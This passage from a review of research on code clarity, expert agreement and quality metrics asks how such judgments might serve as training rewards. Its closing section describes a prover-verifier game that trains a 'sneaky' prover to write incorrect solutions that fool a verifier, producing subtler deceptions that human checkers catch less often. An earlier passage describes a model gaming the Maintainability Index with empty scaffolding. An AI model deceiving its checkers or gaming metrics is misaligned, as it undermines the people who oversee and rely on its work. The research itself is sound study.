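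Of 2,872 pairs of ratings for the same class, 73.4% differed on at least one of the five questions. If the answers were independent, two experts with a 77% chance of matching on each question would still differ on at least one about 73% of the time. The two experts differed by more than one point per question on average in 17.2% of pairs, and by more than two points in a little over 1%. One class got almost opposite ratings from two experts on all five questions. Either view was defensible, because the class mixed simple and complex methods and had unhelpful variable names but good documentation.

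These percentages can also overstate how well the experts agree. More than half of the classes received the most favorable label for overall maintainability, so two people who usually say that code is fine will often agree even if they can't tell good code from bad. The experts also saw each class in isolation, so the study can't show whether they would agree about faults that involve several files, such as the tangled warning in FrontierCode.

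Experts from the same company conflicted less. Within one firm, only 9.9% of pairs showed the larger kind of conflict. This might be because the experts shared habits or because they were familiar with the same type of software, but Schnappinger and colleagues had too few ratings per class to tell which.

### A stable average from people who disagree

Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, give the clearest example of a group that looks unanimous while its members differ. They recruited about 300 laypeople online for each of three studies and showed them four short mathematical arguments, including Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100. In one study, people rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings. In another, they compared the arguments with clips of piano music instead. In the third, they rated the arguments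 and paintings for beauty and nine other qualities.

For the paintings, the group's reliability was 0.93 on Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when judges are perfectly consistent. But the median correlation between one person's ranking and the average of everyone else's was only 0.22. For music, the figures were 0.72 and 0.09. In Scientific American's *Comparing Beauty in Math and Art*, Inglis called the findings counterintuitive but persuasive. His own work had led him to expect unstable judgments.

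The high and low numbers are compatible. If any two judges correlate at *ρ* on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Individual differences average out as *k* grows, so *R<sub>k</sub>* approaches 1 even when *ρ* is tiny. With about 230 people left in the painting study after exclusions, an alpha of 0.93 implies that two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.05. The expected correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's is then 0.22, which matches what Johnson and Steinerberger found. The same calculation for music gives 0.09, which also matches their result.

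The formula makes the other studies roughly comparable. The last column shows how many judges each would need to reach a reliability of 0.9.

| Judges and task | Judges pooled | Reliability of the group | Implied agreement between two judges | Judges needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople matching arguments to paintings | 232 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 157 |
| Laypeople rating the beauty of arguments | 206 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 57 |
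| British mathematicians comparing equations for beauty | 12 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 42 |
| Students rating the readability of Java | 120 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Auckland mathematicians comparing proofs for explanatory value | 8 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 10 |

The figures for comparisons are rough, and they understate how much the judges' tastes agree. A mathematician who makes 20 comparisons among 20 equations sees each equation only about twice, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from sparse data. With nine proofs, each proof comes up more than four times.

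Even so, much of the conflict between the mathematical studies disappears. Individual mathematicians seem to agree only weakly on beauty, which fits the wide spread of ratings for the anthology proof, but the average judgment of a few dozen is fairly stable. Two groups of 24 drawn from the same population should produce scales that correlate at about 0.84, and the British and Chinese scales correlated at 0.85, so there is no sign that the two groups' average tastes differ. Individuals seem to agree more on explanatory value, though probably in part because the set of proofs was easy. None of these studies had the same mathematicians both rate and compare the same proofs, which would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of the method from that of the quality being judged.

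Laypeople's average judgments may be stable and still not match those of experts. Eight professional mathematicians also did the painting task, and the rank correlation between their results and the laypeople's was 0.32, too low to rule out chance with so few experts.

### What training does with partial agreement

Pairwise choices from enough competent judges yield average preferences that another panel would largely reproduce, which is encouraging for developers. A reward model can also pool evidence across items, so even if only one expert sees each pair, thousands of pairs will show that experts tend to prefer, say, shorter functions.

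But optimization can turn a slight average preference into a nearly uniform style. Suppose 60% of maintainers prefer terse code and 40% prefer heavily documented code, and that each of them picks the favored style 88% of the time. Terse code then wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58%, of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry gap is only 0.31. Under the usual training objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the preferred style by

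$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where Δ*r* is the gap in reward. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 21, so a model that began by writing terse code half the time would end up writing it about 96% of the time. Four in ten maintainers would get the style they dislike almost every time.

How labels are combined can hide this split before training starts. Schnappinger and colleagues merged their ratings with an algorithm that estimates how error-prone each expert is and which label is most probable for each class, repeating until both estimates settle. It gives less weight to experts who often differ from the others. This works well if there is one true label and some experts are careless, but it counts the minority taste as error when there are two reasonable tastes. Similarly, Buse and Weimer averaged their scores to keep the common factors and leave out personal preference.

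The Technical University of Munich recommends using an expert's average deviation from the consensus as a human baseline for models trained on the maintainability data. This is a fair test of whether a model has learned the consensus, but a model can beat the baseline without having better judgment than the experts, because it is trained to predict the group's view, while the experts were giving their own opinions.

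Developers can avoid some of the loss from averaging by recording who made each judgment and first checking whether the judges fall into groups. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* proposes models that consider the reader's preferences as well as the code. For a tool that works on one project, the taste of that project's maintainers is probably a better target than a worldwide average. Narrower questions may also help. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) used interviews with 15 developers to identify 12 aspects of readability, which 390 programmers then assessed in 120 AI-generated snippets. Labels for separate aspects can at least show whether two people disagree about the names or the structure.

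Agreement among raters doesn't establish that their judgments are valid. If disagreement is pure noise, agreement does set an upper limit on validity, because a judgment's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the judgment's reliability. In the Java study, that limit is about 0.56 for one student and 0.95 for the average of 20 students. But disagreement isn't always noise. A maintainer who remembers why a certain design failed five years ago may be the only one to mark it down, and a consensus algorithm would treat that correct warning as a mistake.

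Agreement among experts does not guarantee that their judgments predict defects, since experts can share a taste that has nothing to do with defects. Researchers therefore have to compare the judgments with what later happens to the code. Schnappinger and colleagues chose older releases of some projects so that others could check the experts' opinions against the maintenance effort that followed.

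## Observational studies of code quality, defects and maintenance cost

Most studies use a metric, a number that a program calculates from the code, instead of expert ratings, and compare it with defects, repair times or analyzer warnings. Researchers rarely have experts rate thousands of files and then track which ones develop defects. Studies that use metrics can cover millions of lines, but they provide only indirect evidence about expert judgment.

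### Scoring a function by hand

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. The count starts at 1 and goes up by 1 for each loop or condition. Cognitive complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017, is meant to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds 1 for each break in the linear flow, plus 1 for each level of nesting around a loop or condition. This function adds up a surcharge for heavy parcels:

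```python
def surcharge(orders):          # cyclomatic +1
    total = 0
    for order in orders:        # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +1
        if order.weight > 20:   # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +2
            if order.express:   # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +3
                total += 30
            else:               # cognitive +1
                total += 15
    return total
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is 4 and its cognitive complexity is 7.

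The Maintainability Index combines cyclomatic complexity *C*, the number of lines *L* and the Halstead volume *V*. The volume is the number of tokens (names, numbers, keywords and symbols) multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different tokens. A common version runs up to 100, and higher is better:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{100}{171}\left(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,C - 16.2\ln L\right)$$

The function has 36 tokens, 23 of them distinct, so *V* is about 163. The formula subtracts 26.5 points for volume, 35.6 for the nine lines and 0.9 for the branches, which leaves 108 out of 171, or 63 on the final scale. Almost all of the deduction comes from size. Doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 11.2 points before rescaling, as much as adding 49 branches.

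A programmer could move the two conditions into a separate function, `fee(order)`, that returns 0, 30 or 15. The program would do exactly the same thing, but the metrics disagree about whether it has improved:

| Metric | One function | Two functions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 9 | 11 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, total | 4 | 5 |
| Cognitive complexity, total | 7 | 3 |
| Maintainability Index, average | 63 | 70 |

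Code smells are patterns that experienced programmers associate with poor design, such as duplicated code, deep nesting or a class that does too much. The company CodeScene combines the number and severity of smells in a file into a score from 1 to 10, called Code Health.

None of the first three metrics would change if the programmer renamed `orders`, `total` and `weight` to `a`, `b` and `c`. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026), which uses the Maintainability Index as an easily computed benchmark score, notes that the index doesn't capture naming quality or architectural clarity. Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity also can't distinguish the clean warning snippet in FrontierCode from the tangled one, because neither contains a branch.

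### Links with defects and repair time

Buse and Weimer used their students' readability ratings to build an automatic readability score, which they ran on more than 2.2 million lines of code. The score correlated with how often code changed, with defect warnings from a static analyzer and with defect-related messages in the projects' logs. In one test they used low readability to predict which functions had analyzer warnings. *A metric for software readability*, a set of course slides about the work, gives an F-measure of 0.63 for this test. The F-measure combines precision (the share of flagged functions that had warnings) with recall (the share of functions with warnings that the score flagged). The result is modest, since flagging every function would give 0.67 if half of them had warnings.

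A warning also differs from a defect that users run into. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) used defects that companies had recorded in Jira, a work-tracking system. It covered 30,737 files in 39 private codebases over 6 to 12 months, and grouped the files by Code Health into healthy (8 or above), warning (4 to 8) and alert (below 4).

| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
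| Recorded defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average development time per issue, in hours | 130 | 232 | 292 |
| Average longest time for an issue, in hours | 252 | 567 | 2,166 |

Alert files had about 15 times as many defects as healthy files, and issues in them took more than twice as long to resolve. Healthy files still contained about 62% of all defects because there were so many of them. Resolution time is the elapsed time from when a developer marked an issue as in progress to the last related commit. If one commit changed several files, each file got the same time, so the times for individual files are imprecise.

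Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the metric, and all the codebases came from its customers. *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), a follow-up with finer levels of Code Health, found that development was generally faster in healthier code, but the least healthy files were not the slowest to work on.

Defects could also cause complexity, because bug fixes often add special cases, and each special case adds a branch. *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* (2021) found that bug-fixing commits tend to make complexity metrics worse. A file may therefore score badly partly because developers have already fixed many bugs in it. Rewarding a model for low complexity during training would also penalize many correct bug fixes.

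It is also unclear which metric to use. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) cites a 2006 study by Nagappan and colleagues, who found that complexity metrics correlated with defects reported after release in commercial software, but that different metrics did so in different projects.

### The size confound

Longer files have room for more branches and more defects. Suppose that every file has one branch per 10 lines and an average of one defect per 500 lines, however well it is designed. A 200-line file then has 20 branches and an average of 0.4 defects, while a 3,000-line file has 300 branches and an average of 6 defects. The long file has 15 times as many defects, the same ratio as in *Code Red*, although each of its lines is no more likely to contain one. Splitting it into fifteen 200-line files would reduce the average to 0.4 defects per file but leave the total unchanged.

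Tornhill and Borg counted defects per file, so file size could account for a good part of the 15-fold difference in defects. They did check the effect of size on repair time, and the number of added lines correlated at only 0.13 with the average time to resolve an issue, while Code Health correlated at −0.58. Size therefore seems a less likely explanation for the slower repairs than for the extra defects.

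El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001), in *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, pointed out that none of the earlier validation studies had controlled for the size of a class, which groups data with the functions that use it. When they compared the metrics with faults, they found the expected links, but these disappeared once they controlled for size. According to Tahir and Xiao (2021), a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues also found that size had a significant confounding effect on most such metrics, and both teams recommended always controlling for it.

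*Quantifying the effect of code smells on maintenance effort* (2013) found the same pattern. Sjøberg and colleagues hired six developers to change four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. Software recorded how long each developer spent on each file. After adjustment for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells was significantly associated with more effort. Six developers is a small sample, but the study measured working time, which is closer to maintenance cost than the elapsed time in *Code Red*.

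A much larger dataset makes it possible to follow the adjustment step by step. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had AI models write their own versions from the functions' descriptions. They then correlated metrics with the number of analyzer warnings. For the human-written Java code, the number of warnings correlated at 0.55 with length and at about 0.49 with cyclomatic complexity. The standard formula for removing the effect of a third variable is

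$$r_{cw \cdot l} = \frac{r_{cw} - r_{cl}\,r_{wl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cl}^2)(1-r_{wl}^2)}}$$

where *c* is complexity, *w* is warnings and *l* is length. If complexity and length correlate at 0.76, the top of the fraction is 0.49 − 0.76 × 0.55, or 0.07, and the whole expression comes to 0.13. Improta and colleagues obtained that figure. The correlation for the Maintainability Index went from −0.51 to −0.01, so for this code the index told them almost nothing that a line count would not.

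Even the remaining correlation of 0.13 may be too high, because part of it is between cyclomatic complexity and itself. The Java analyzer has a rule against high cyclomatic complexity, and that rule produced 15,435 of the 202,129 warnings about human-written code.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to adjusting for size at all. A confounder has to come causally before the variable it distorts, and he argued that size doesn't come before the other metrics. For example, if a programmer copies a block of code five times, the duplication makes the file long. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the harm done by duplication from the estimate. The adjusted figures may therefore understate the harm done by bad design. They are still useful to a developer choosing a reward, because they show whether using a metric works better than simply rewarding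 shorter code.

### Complexity and understanding

A metric that doesn't predict defects might still predict how well people understand code. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner combined data from ten earlier experiments in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), covering about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets. They calculated each snippet's cognitive complexity and correlated it with the average result for the people who had read that snippet.

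| What the experiments measured | Datasets | Average correlation with complexity | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how understandable it is | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer over complex snippets and rated them as somewhat harder to understand. Their accuracy depended much less on complexity, and in some datasets they did better on the complex snippets. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for the difficulty by taking more time. The extra time adds to maintenance work, and a programmer with a deadline may not have it. But complex snippets also tend to be longer, and these correlations don't separate time spent working out the logic from time spent reading more lines.

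Simone Scalabrino and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in one of the ten experiments. They had 63 professional developers study 50 Java methods, rate them and answer questions about them. They then tested 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the developers' experience. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, only one metric correlated even weakly with the time developers took, at 0.11, and the strongest correlation with the ratings was −0.13. Repeating the analysis with a larger sample didn't change the result. Models that combined several metrics did better, though, and a reanalysis by other researchers found a small but significant link.

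Some of the gap between 0.11 and 0.54 probably comes from averaging many readers' times for each snippet, which raises correlations just as pooling judges raises reliability. A metric can therefore be useful for comparing large collections of code but predict poorly whether a particular developer will understand a particular function.

### Code written by models

Improta and colleagues found that the AI models' functions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones. The models' code also scored better on the Maintainability Index, which the researchers attribute to its shortness rather than better engineering. In Java, a security analyzer flagged 3.0% of the human functions, 6.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder's, 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 19.6% of DeepSeek-Coder's. The human code was also safer in Python, but in C it had the most high-severity warnings, mainly about buffer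 overflows. After adjustment for size, no metric had a correlation above 0.21 with security warnings in any language, for the human code or any model's.

In DeepSeek-Coder's Python outputs, a higher Maintainability Index went with more warnings about the design of functions and classes (size-adjusted correlation of 0.49), the reverse of what the index is supposed to show. The model often wrote simple scaffolding, such as nearly empty classes, which scores highly on the index but triggers the analyzer's warnings. A model trained to raise the index could easily learn to do the same.

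*Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) looked at whether correct code is also well structured. Four models from 2023 to 2025 each attempted 85 short C# tasks. Correctness correlated at only 0.075 with a quality score based on complexity, nesting, style and similar features, and Ghalandarian and colleagues concluded that the two are independent.

Their data can't support such a firm conclusion, because only 16 of the 340 solutions failed. With so few failures, the correlation would be only about 0.21 even if passing code scored a standard deviation higher than failing code. A correlation of 0.075 corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Correctness is also one of the five parts of the quality score, which should raise the correlation.

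Other evidence does suggest that the link is weak. Kadam cites a preprint from Sonar, a company that sells code analyzers, which found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that passing programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, tended to be longer than failing ones, with somewhat more comments and blank lines. A preference for the shortest program could therefore favor incorrect programs.

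The C# study also suggests a second confounder, task difficulty. When two models solved the same problem, the complexity of their solutions correlated at 0.63 to 0.69, because harder problems need more branches regardless of which model solves them. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so task difficulty affects all the answers in a group equally. Correlations across tasks are therefore poor predictors of how a complexity reward would affect training. A better test would compare several correct solutions to one problem.

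### Changing the requirement

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, measured maintainability more directly, by changing what the code had to do. After a model had solved a programming problem, they altered the problem, for example by adding a feature or changing the form of the input, and had GPT-4o-mini modify the original code to fit. They measured how often at least one of five attempts passed the new tests.

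They compared a plain model with three systems in which several copies of a model take on different roles. AgentCoder and MapCoder aim at correct code. MaintainCoder, their own system, also plans a structure of small parts with clear responsibilities. On one set of contest problems, the results were:

| Base model and system | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Passed after the change |
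|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 56.1 | 6.4 | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini with AgentCoder | 60.9 | 8.3 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with MapCoder | 63.6 | 8.2 | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini with MaintainCoder | 60.5 | 2.7 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 54.4 | 7.0 | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with AgentCoder | 42.2 | 15.2 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with MapCoder | 47.9 | 15.1 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with MaintainCoder | 57.9 | 3.5 | 36.7% |

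With GPT-4o-mini, the code with the highest index was the hardest to modify. Wang and colleagues conclude that metrics of this kind fail to reflect maintenance effort. This conclusion is stronger than their results support, because with DeepSeek-V3 the index and the pass rate rose and fell together, and with both models the code with the lowest cyclomatic complexity was the easiest to change.

It isn't clear how much of MaintainCoder's advantage comes from better structure, because its first solutions were also correct more often (57% of the time, against 46% for GPT-4o-mini alone), and code that starts out wrong is harder to extend. Wang and colleagues designed both the system and the benchmark. Their maintainer was a fairly weak model, so a person or a newer model might handle the poorly structured code better.

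### Whether healthy code is safer for AI to edit

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, reduced the size problem by choosing files of similar length. They took 5,000 working Python solutions to contest problems, each between 60 and 120 lines long. Half scored at least 9 for Code Health and half scored less. They asked AI models to refactor each file, or improve its design without changing what it does. They counted a file as broken if it then failed any of its original tests.

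| Model | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% |
| GLM-4-32B | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Granite 4.0 | 54% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

The difference was statistically significant for the first five models but not for the two Claude setups, which Borg and colleagues tested on only 1,000 files. Healthy files broke 17% less often than unhealthy ones with Sonnet 4.5 and 27% less often with Claude Code. Those reductions are about as large as the smaller models' reductions, so the effect may have been real but too small to detect in that sample. In absolute terms, the effect was only one to three percentage points, and it could be smaller for today's stronger models.

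Code Health was also of little use for predicting which individual files would break. Borg and colleagues built simple decision trees from Code Health, length and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the code is to a language model. The trees scored between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Code Health was the most informative of the three measures, although the files varied so little in length that length had little chance to matter. The design also doesn't rule out that harder problems lead to both messier code and riskier edits.

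### From metrics back to expert judgment

None of these studies had experts rate a set of files and then counted the defects that followed. The evidence linking expert judgment to defects is therefore indirect and relies on metrics. Borg and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, Code Health matched the expert maintainability ratings in Schnappinger and colleagues' dataset better than competing metrics did, and better than the average individual expert did. *Code Red* links Code Health to defects. Together, these findings suggest, but do not show, that the experts' ratings would predict defects too.

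That doesn't follow. If a metric correlates at *a* with experts' ratings and at *b* with freedom from defects, the correlation between the ratings and freedom from defects can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, the correlation between expert judgments and defects could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. The experts might predict defects much better than the metric does, or their judgments might be weakly correlated with defects in the wrong direction. The correlation is certain to be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1, and correlations in this field are rarely that high.

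Some indirect evidence supports the experts' judgments. Never Work in Theory's *Three Papers on Readability* (2021) describes a replication of Buse and Weimer's work on 20 systems with 3 million lines of code. When the researchers added features of the text, such as names and comments, their model matched people's readability ratings more closely and predicted analyzer warnings more accurately. The improvement in both suggests that the ratings are related to the warnings.

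Developers' own changes also show that they partly agree with the metrics. *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* found that commits meant to improve code generally reduced its size and complexity. This shows what developers consider an improvement, but not whether the code later had fewer bugs.

The size confound may affect human ratings as well. *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics* (2021) describes a later model that fitted Buse and Weimer's ratings better than their own 25 features did. It used only three features: the number of lines, Halstead volume, and entropy, which measures how varied the code is. The first two measure size, so a reward model trained on such ratings could mostly reward short code. Before using the reward model, a developer could adjust the ratings for size, as El Emam and colleagues did for metrics, and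 check whether the ratings still predict anything among programs of equal length.

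## Experiments in which people read, check or change the work

Unclear code is often long and solves a hard problem, so studies of existing files can't easily isolate the effect of clarity. Experimenters can come closer by giving people versions of the same work that differ in presentation, or by randomly assigning people to different versions, and then recording how well they check or change the work. The results can help show whether clear or pleasing work helps people find errors or just makes them more willing to believe it.

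### Checkable work and convincing work

Work is checkable if a reader can tell whether it is correct, and convincing if a reader tends to accept it. Suppose reviewers judge 100 correct programs and 100 incorrect ones. Someone then rewrites all 200 in a clearer style without changing what they do, and new reviewers judge the result. The rewrite could make the programs more checkable or only more convincing:

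| | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved | Total approvals | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 40 | 110 | 130 |
| More checkable | 80 | 25 | 105 | 155 |
| More convincing | 85 | 55 | 140 | 130 |

Reviewers approve more of the correct programs in both the convincing style and the checkable style than in the original, so a researcher has to include incorrect programs to see how the two styles differ. Reviewers judge the checkable style far more accurately than the original, but they approve fewer programs overall. A developer who rewarded approvals would pick the convincing style.

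### Symmetrical sums and confident answers

In very simple arithmetic, symmetry can make a sum more convincing without making it easier to check. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, showed people additions made of dot patterns and had them decide quickly whether each was correct. In two experiments, people accepted more of the additions with symmetrical patterns, whether or not the additions were correct. If symmetry had made the dots easier to count, people should have rejected more of the incorrect additions when the patterns were symmetrical. The result fits the idea that people mistake ease for truth. But anyone with time to count the dots could have ignored the symmetry, so the finding is mainly about first impressions.

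Confident prose has a similar effect on people who check facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. They told the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

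| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates of the three styles may not differ much. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

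The crowdworkers were told to look facts up, but their pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Plain language didn't clearly help. When models used short words and simple sentences, crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers, and the researchers found them in 25.0%. When models used technical terms and long words, the figures were 4.4% and 18.6% respectively.

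Crowdworkers also had trouble judging criteria separately. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though an answer's facts don't depend on the question. A rubric with separate lines for clarity and correctness may therefore not produce independent judgments, at least from people without much training.

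### Names that readers can check

Some kinds of clarity give the reader something to check. These two functions contain the same bug:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = load(a)
    return c.x == a
```

```python
def can_log_in(username, password):
    account = load(username)
    return account.password == username
```

Both functions compare the stored password with the username instead of with the password the user typed. The bug is much easier to see in the second function, because the reader can tell from the names what each value should be and compare that with how the code uses it.

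For *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to look for defects in 15-line functions whose identifiers were full words, abbreviations or unrelated single letters. The researchers timed how long each developer studied the code before reporting the defect. Developers were about 19% faster with full words than with the other two styles.

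Hofmeister and colleagues excluded developers who hadn't found a defect after three attempts, so their result is about how quickly people find a defect, not how many find it. It fits the pooled experiments on cognitive complexity, in which harder code slowed readers more than it reduced their accuracy. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues also found a benefit from longer, more descriptive names.

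However, It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) describes controlled experiments in which different variable names made no significant difference to how well people could modify a function. In a survey from the same research, people strongly associated certain letters with certain types and meanings. A single letter can therefore be informative, such as `i`, which programmers commonly use for a counter. Hofmeister and colleagues deliberately chose letters unrelated to the variable's purpose, which probably made their single-letter code harder to read than most real code with single-letter names.

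The full-word names in the defect experiment were also accurate. A model could name a variable `validated_input` when the code never validates the input, and a reader who trusted that name would be worse off than one who saw `x`. A reward for descriptive names helps people check code only if the names are accurate.

### Changing someone else's code

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to have people maintain the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly gave each of the other participants one of these solutions to extend without AI.

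| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who finished | 40 | 35 |
| Median time, in minutes | 136 | 173 |
| Average Code Health afterward | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time ran from 90 minutes faster with the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the study does not rule out a substantial speedup or a moderate slowdown.

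The time measurements were also imprecise. About half of the participants didn't finish in one sitting, and for them the researchers largely used self-reported estimates instead of recorded times. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted working code, and the times exclude anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing.

Randomization makes the comparison of the two sets of code fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI assistance on the code, because Borg and colleagues let people who preferred AI use it in the first phase. That group included more Java beginners. The participants also did this work in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the result is weak evidence about code that today's agents write largely on their own.

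The experiment's method is more useful than its result to a developer who wants to reward clarity. The two sets of code had almost the same Code Health, so the study can't show whether healthier code is quicker to change. Of the participants who used AI, 79% added comments, compared with 54% of the others, but the study can't separate the effect of comments from that of everything else about their code. A more informative experiment would have maintainers rate many working solutions to the same task, then randomly assign new developers to extend either high-rated or low-rated ones.

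Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. A medium effect (*d* = 0.5) takes about 63 per group, in line with the 128 participants that Borg and colleagues had planned for. A small effect (*d* = 0.2) takes nearly 800 people in all. At roughly two and a half hours each, that is about 2,000 hours of programming for a single comparison. Maintenance time can therefore serve as an occasional held-out measure, but it is far too slow to be a training reward.

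### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models directly to write "legible" solutions, meaning ones that are clear and easy to check. They used grade-school math problems with known answers.

The experiment began with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Rewarding only correctness can therefore destroy clarity the model had before training, which is one of the better arguments for rewarding clarity too.

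Their alternative was a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller model that scores them, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The researchers trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier. Half the time its prompt put it in a helpful role, which called for correct solutions that the verifier would accept. The rest of the time the prompt put it in a "sneaky" role, which called for incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept.

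The next round's verifier then learned from the new deceptive solutions, so the same tricks were less likely to work again. The prover's reward depended on how far the verifier's score was above or below the average for that problem. For example:

| Solution | Verifier's score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
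| Incorrect and convincing | +1.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Unconvincing, correct or not | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Formally, the goal has two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write. A merely convincing prover can meet the completeness condition if its answers are correct, but only soundness protects the reader from errors. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for progress toward both.

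Over the rounds, it took more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems. To test whether people benefited too, the researchers had 75 contractors make almost 16,000 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each. The contractors saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, so their accuracy measured how well they could check the solutions, not just how willing they were to approve them. They became faster and more accurate in later rounds. By the end, the helpful prover solved considerably more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were as easy to judge.

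But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suspect that the tax could be reduced by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the reasoning into a readable solution.

The game also produces a model skilled at deception. The same model plays the helpful and sneaky provers under different prompts, and its mistakes in the sneaky role became subtler. In a pilot, 10 contractors became worse at catching these mistakes in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

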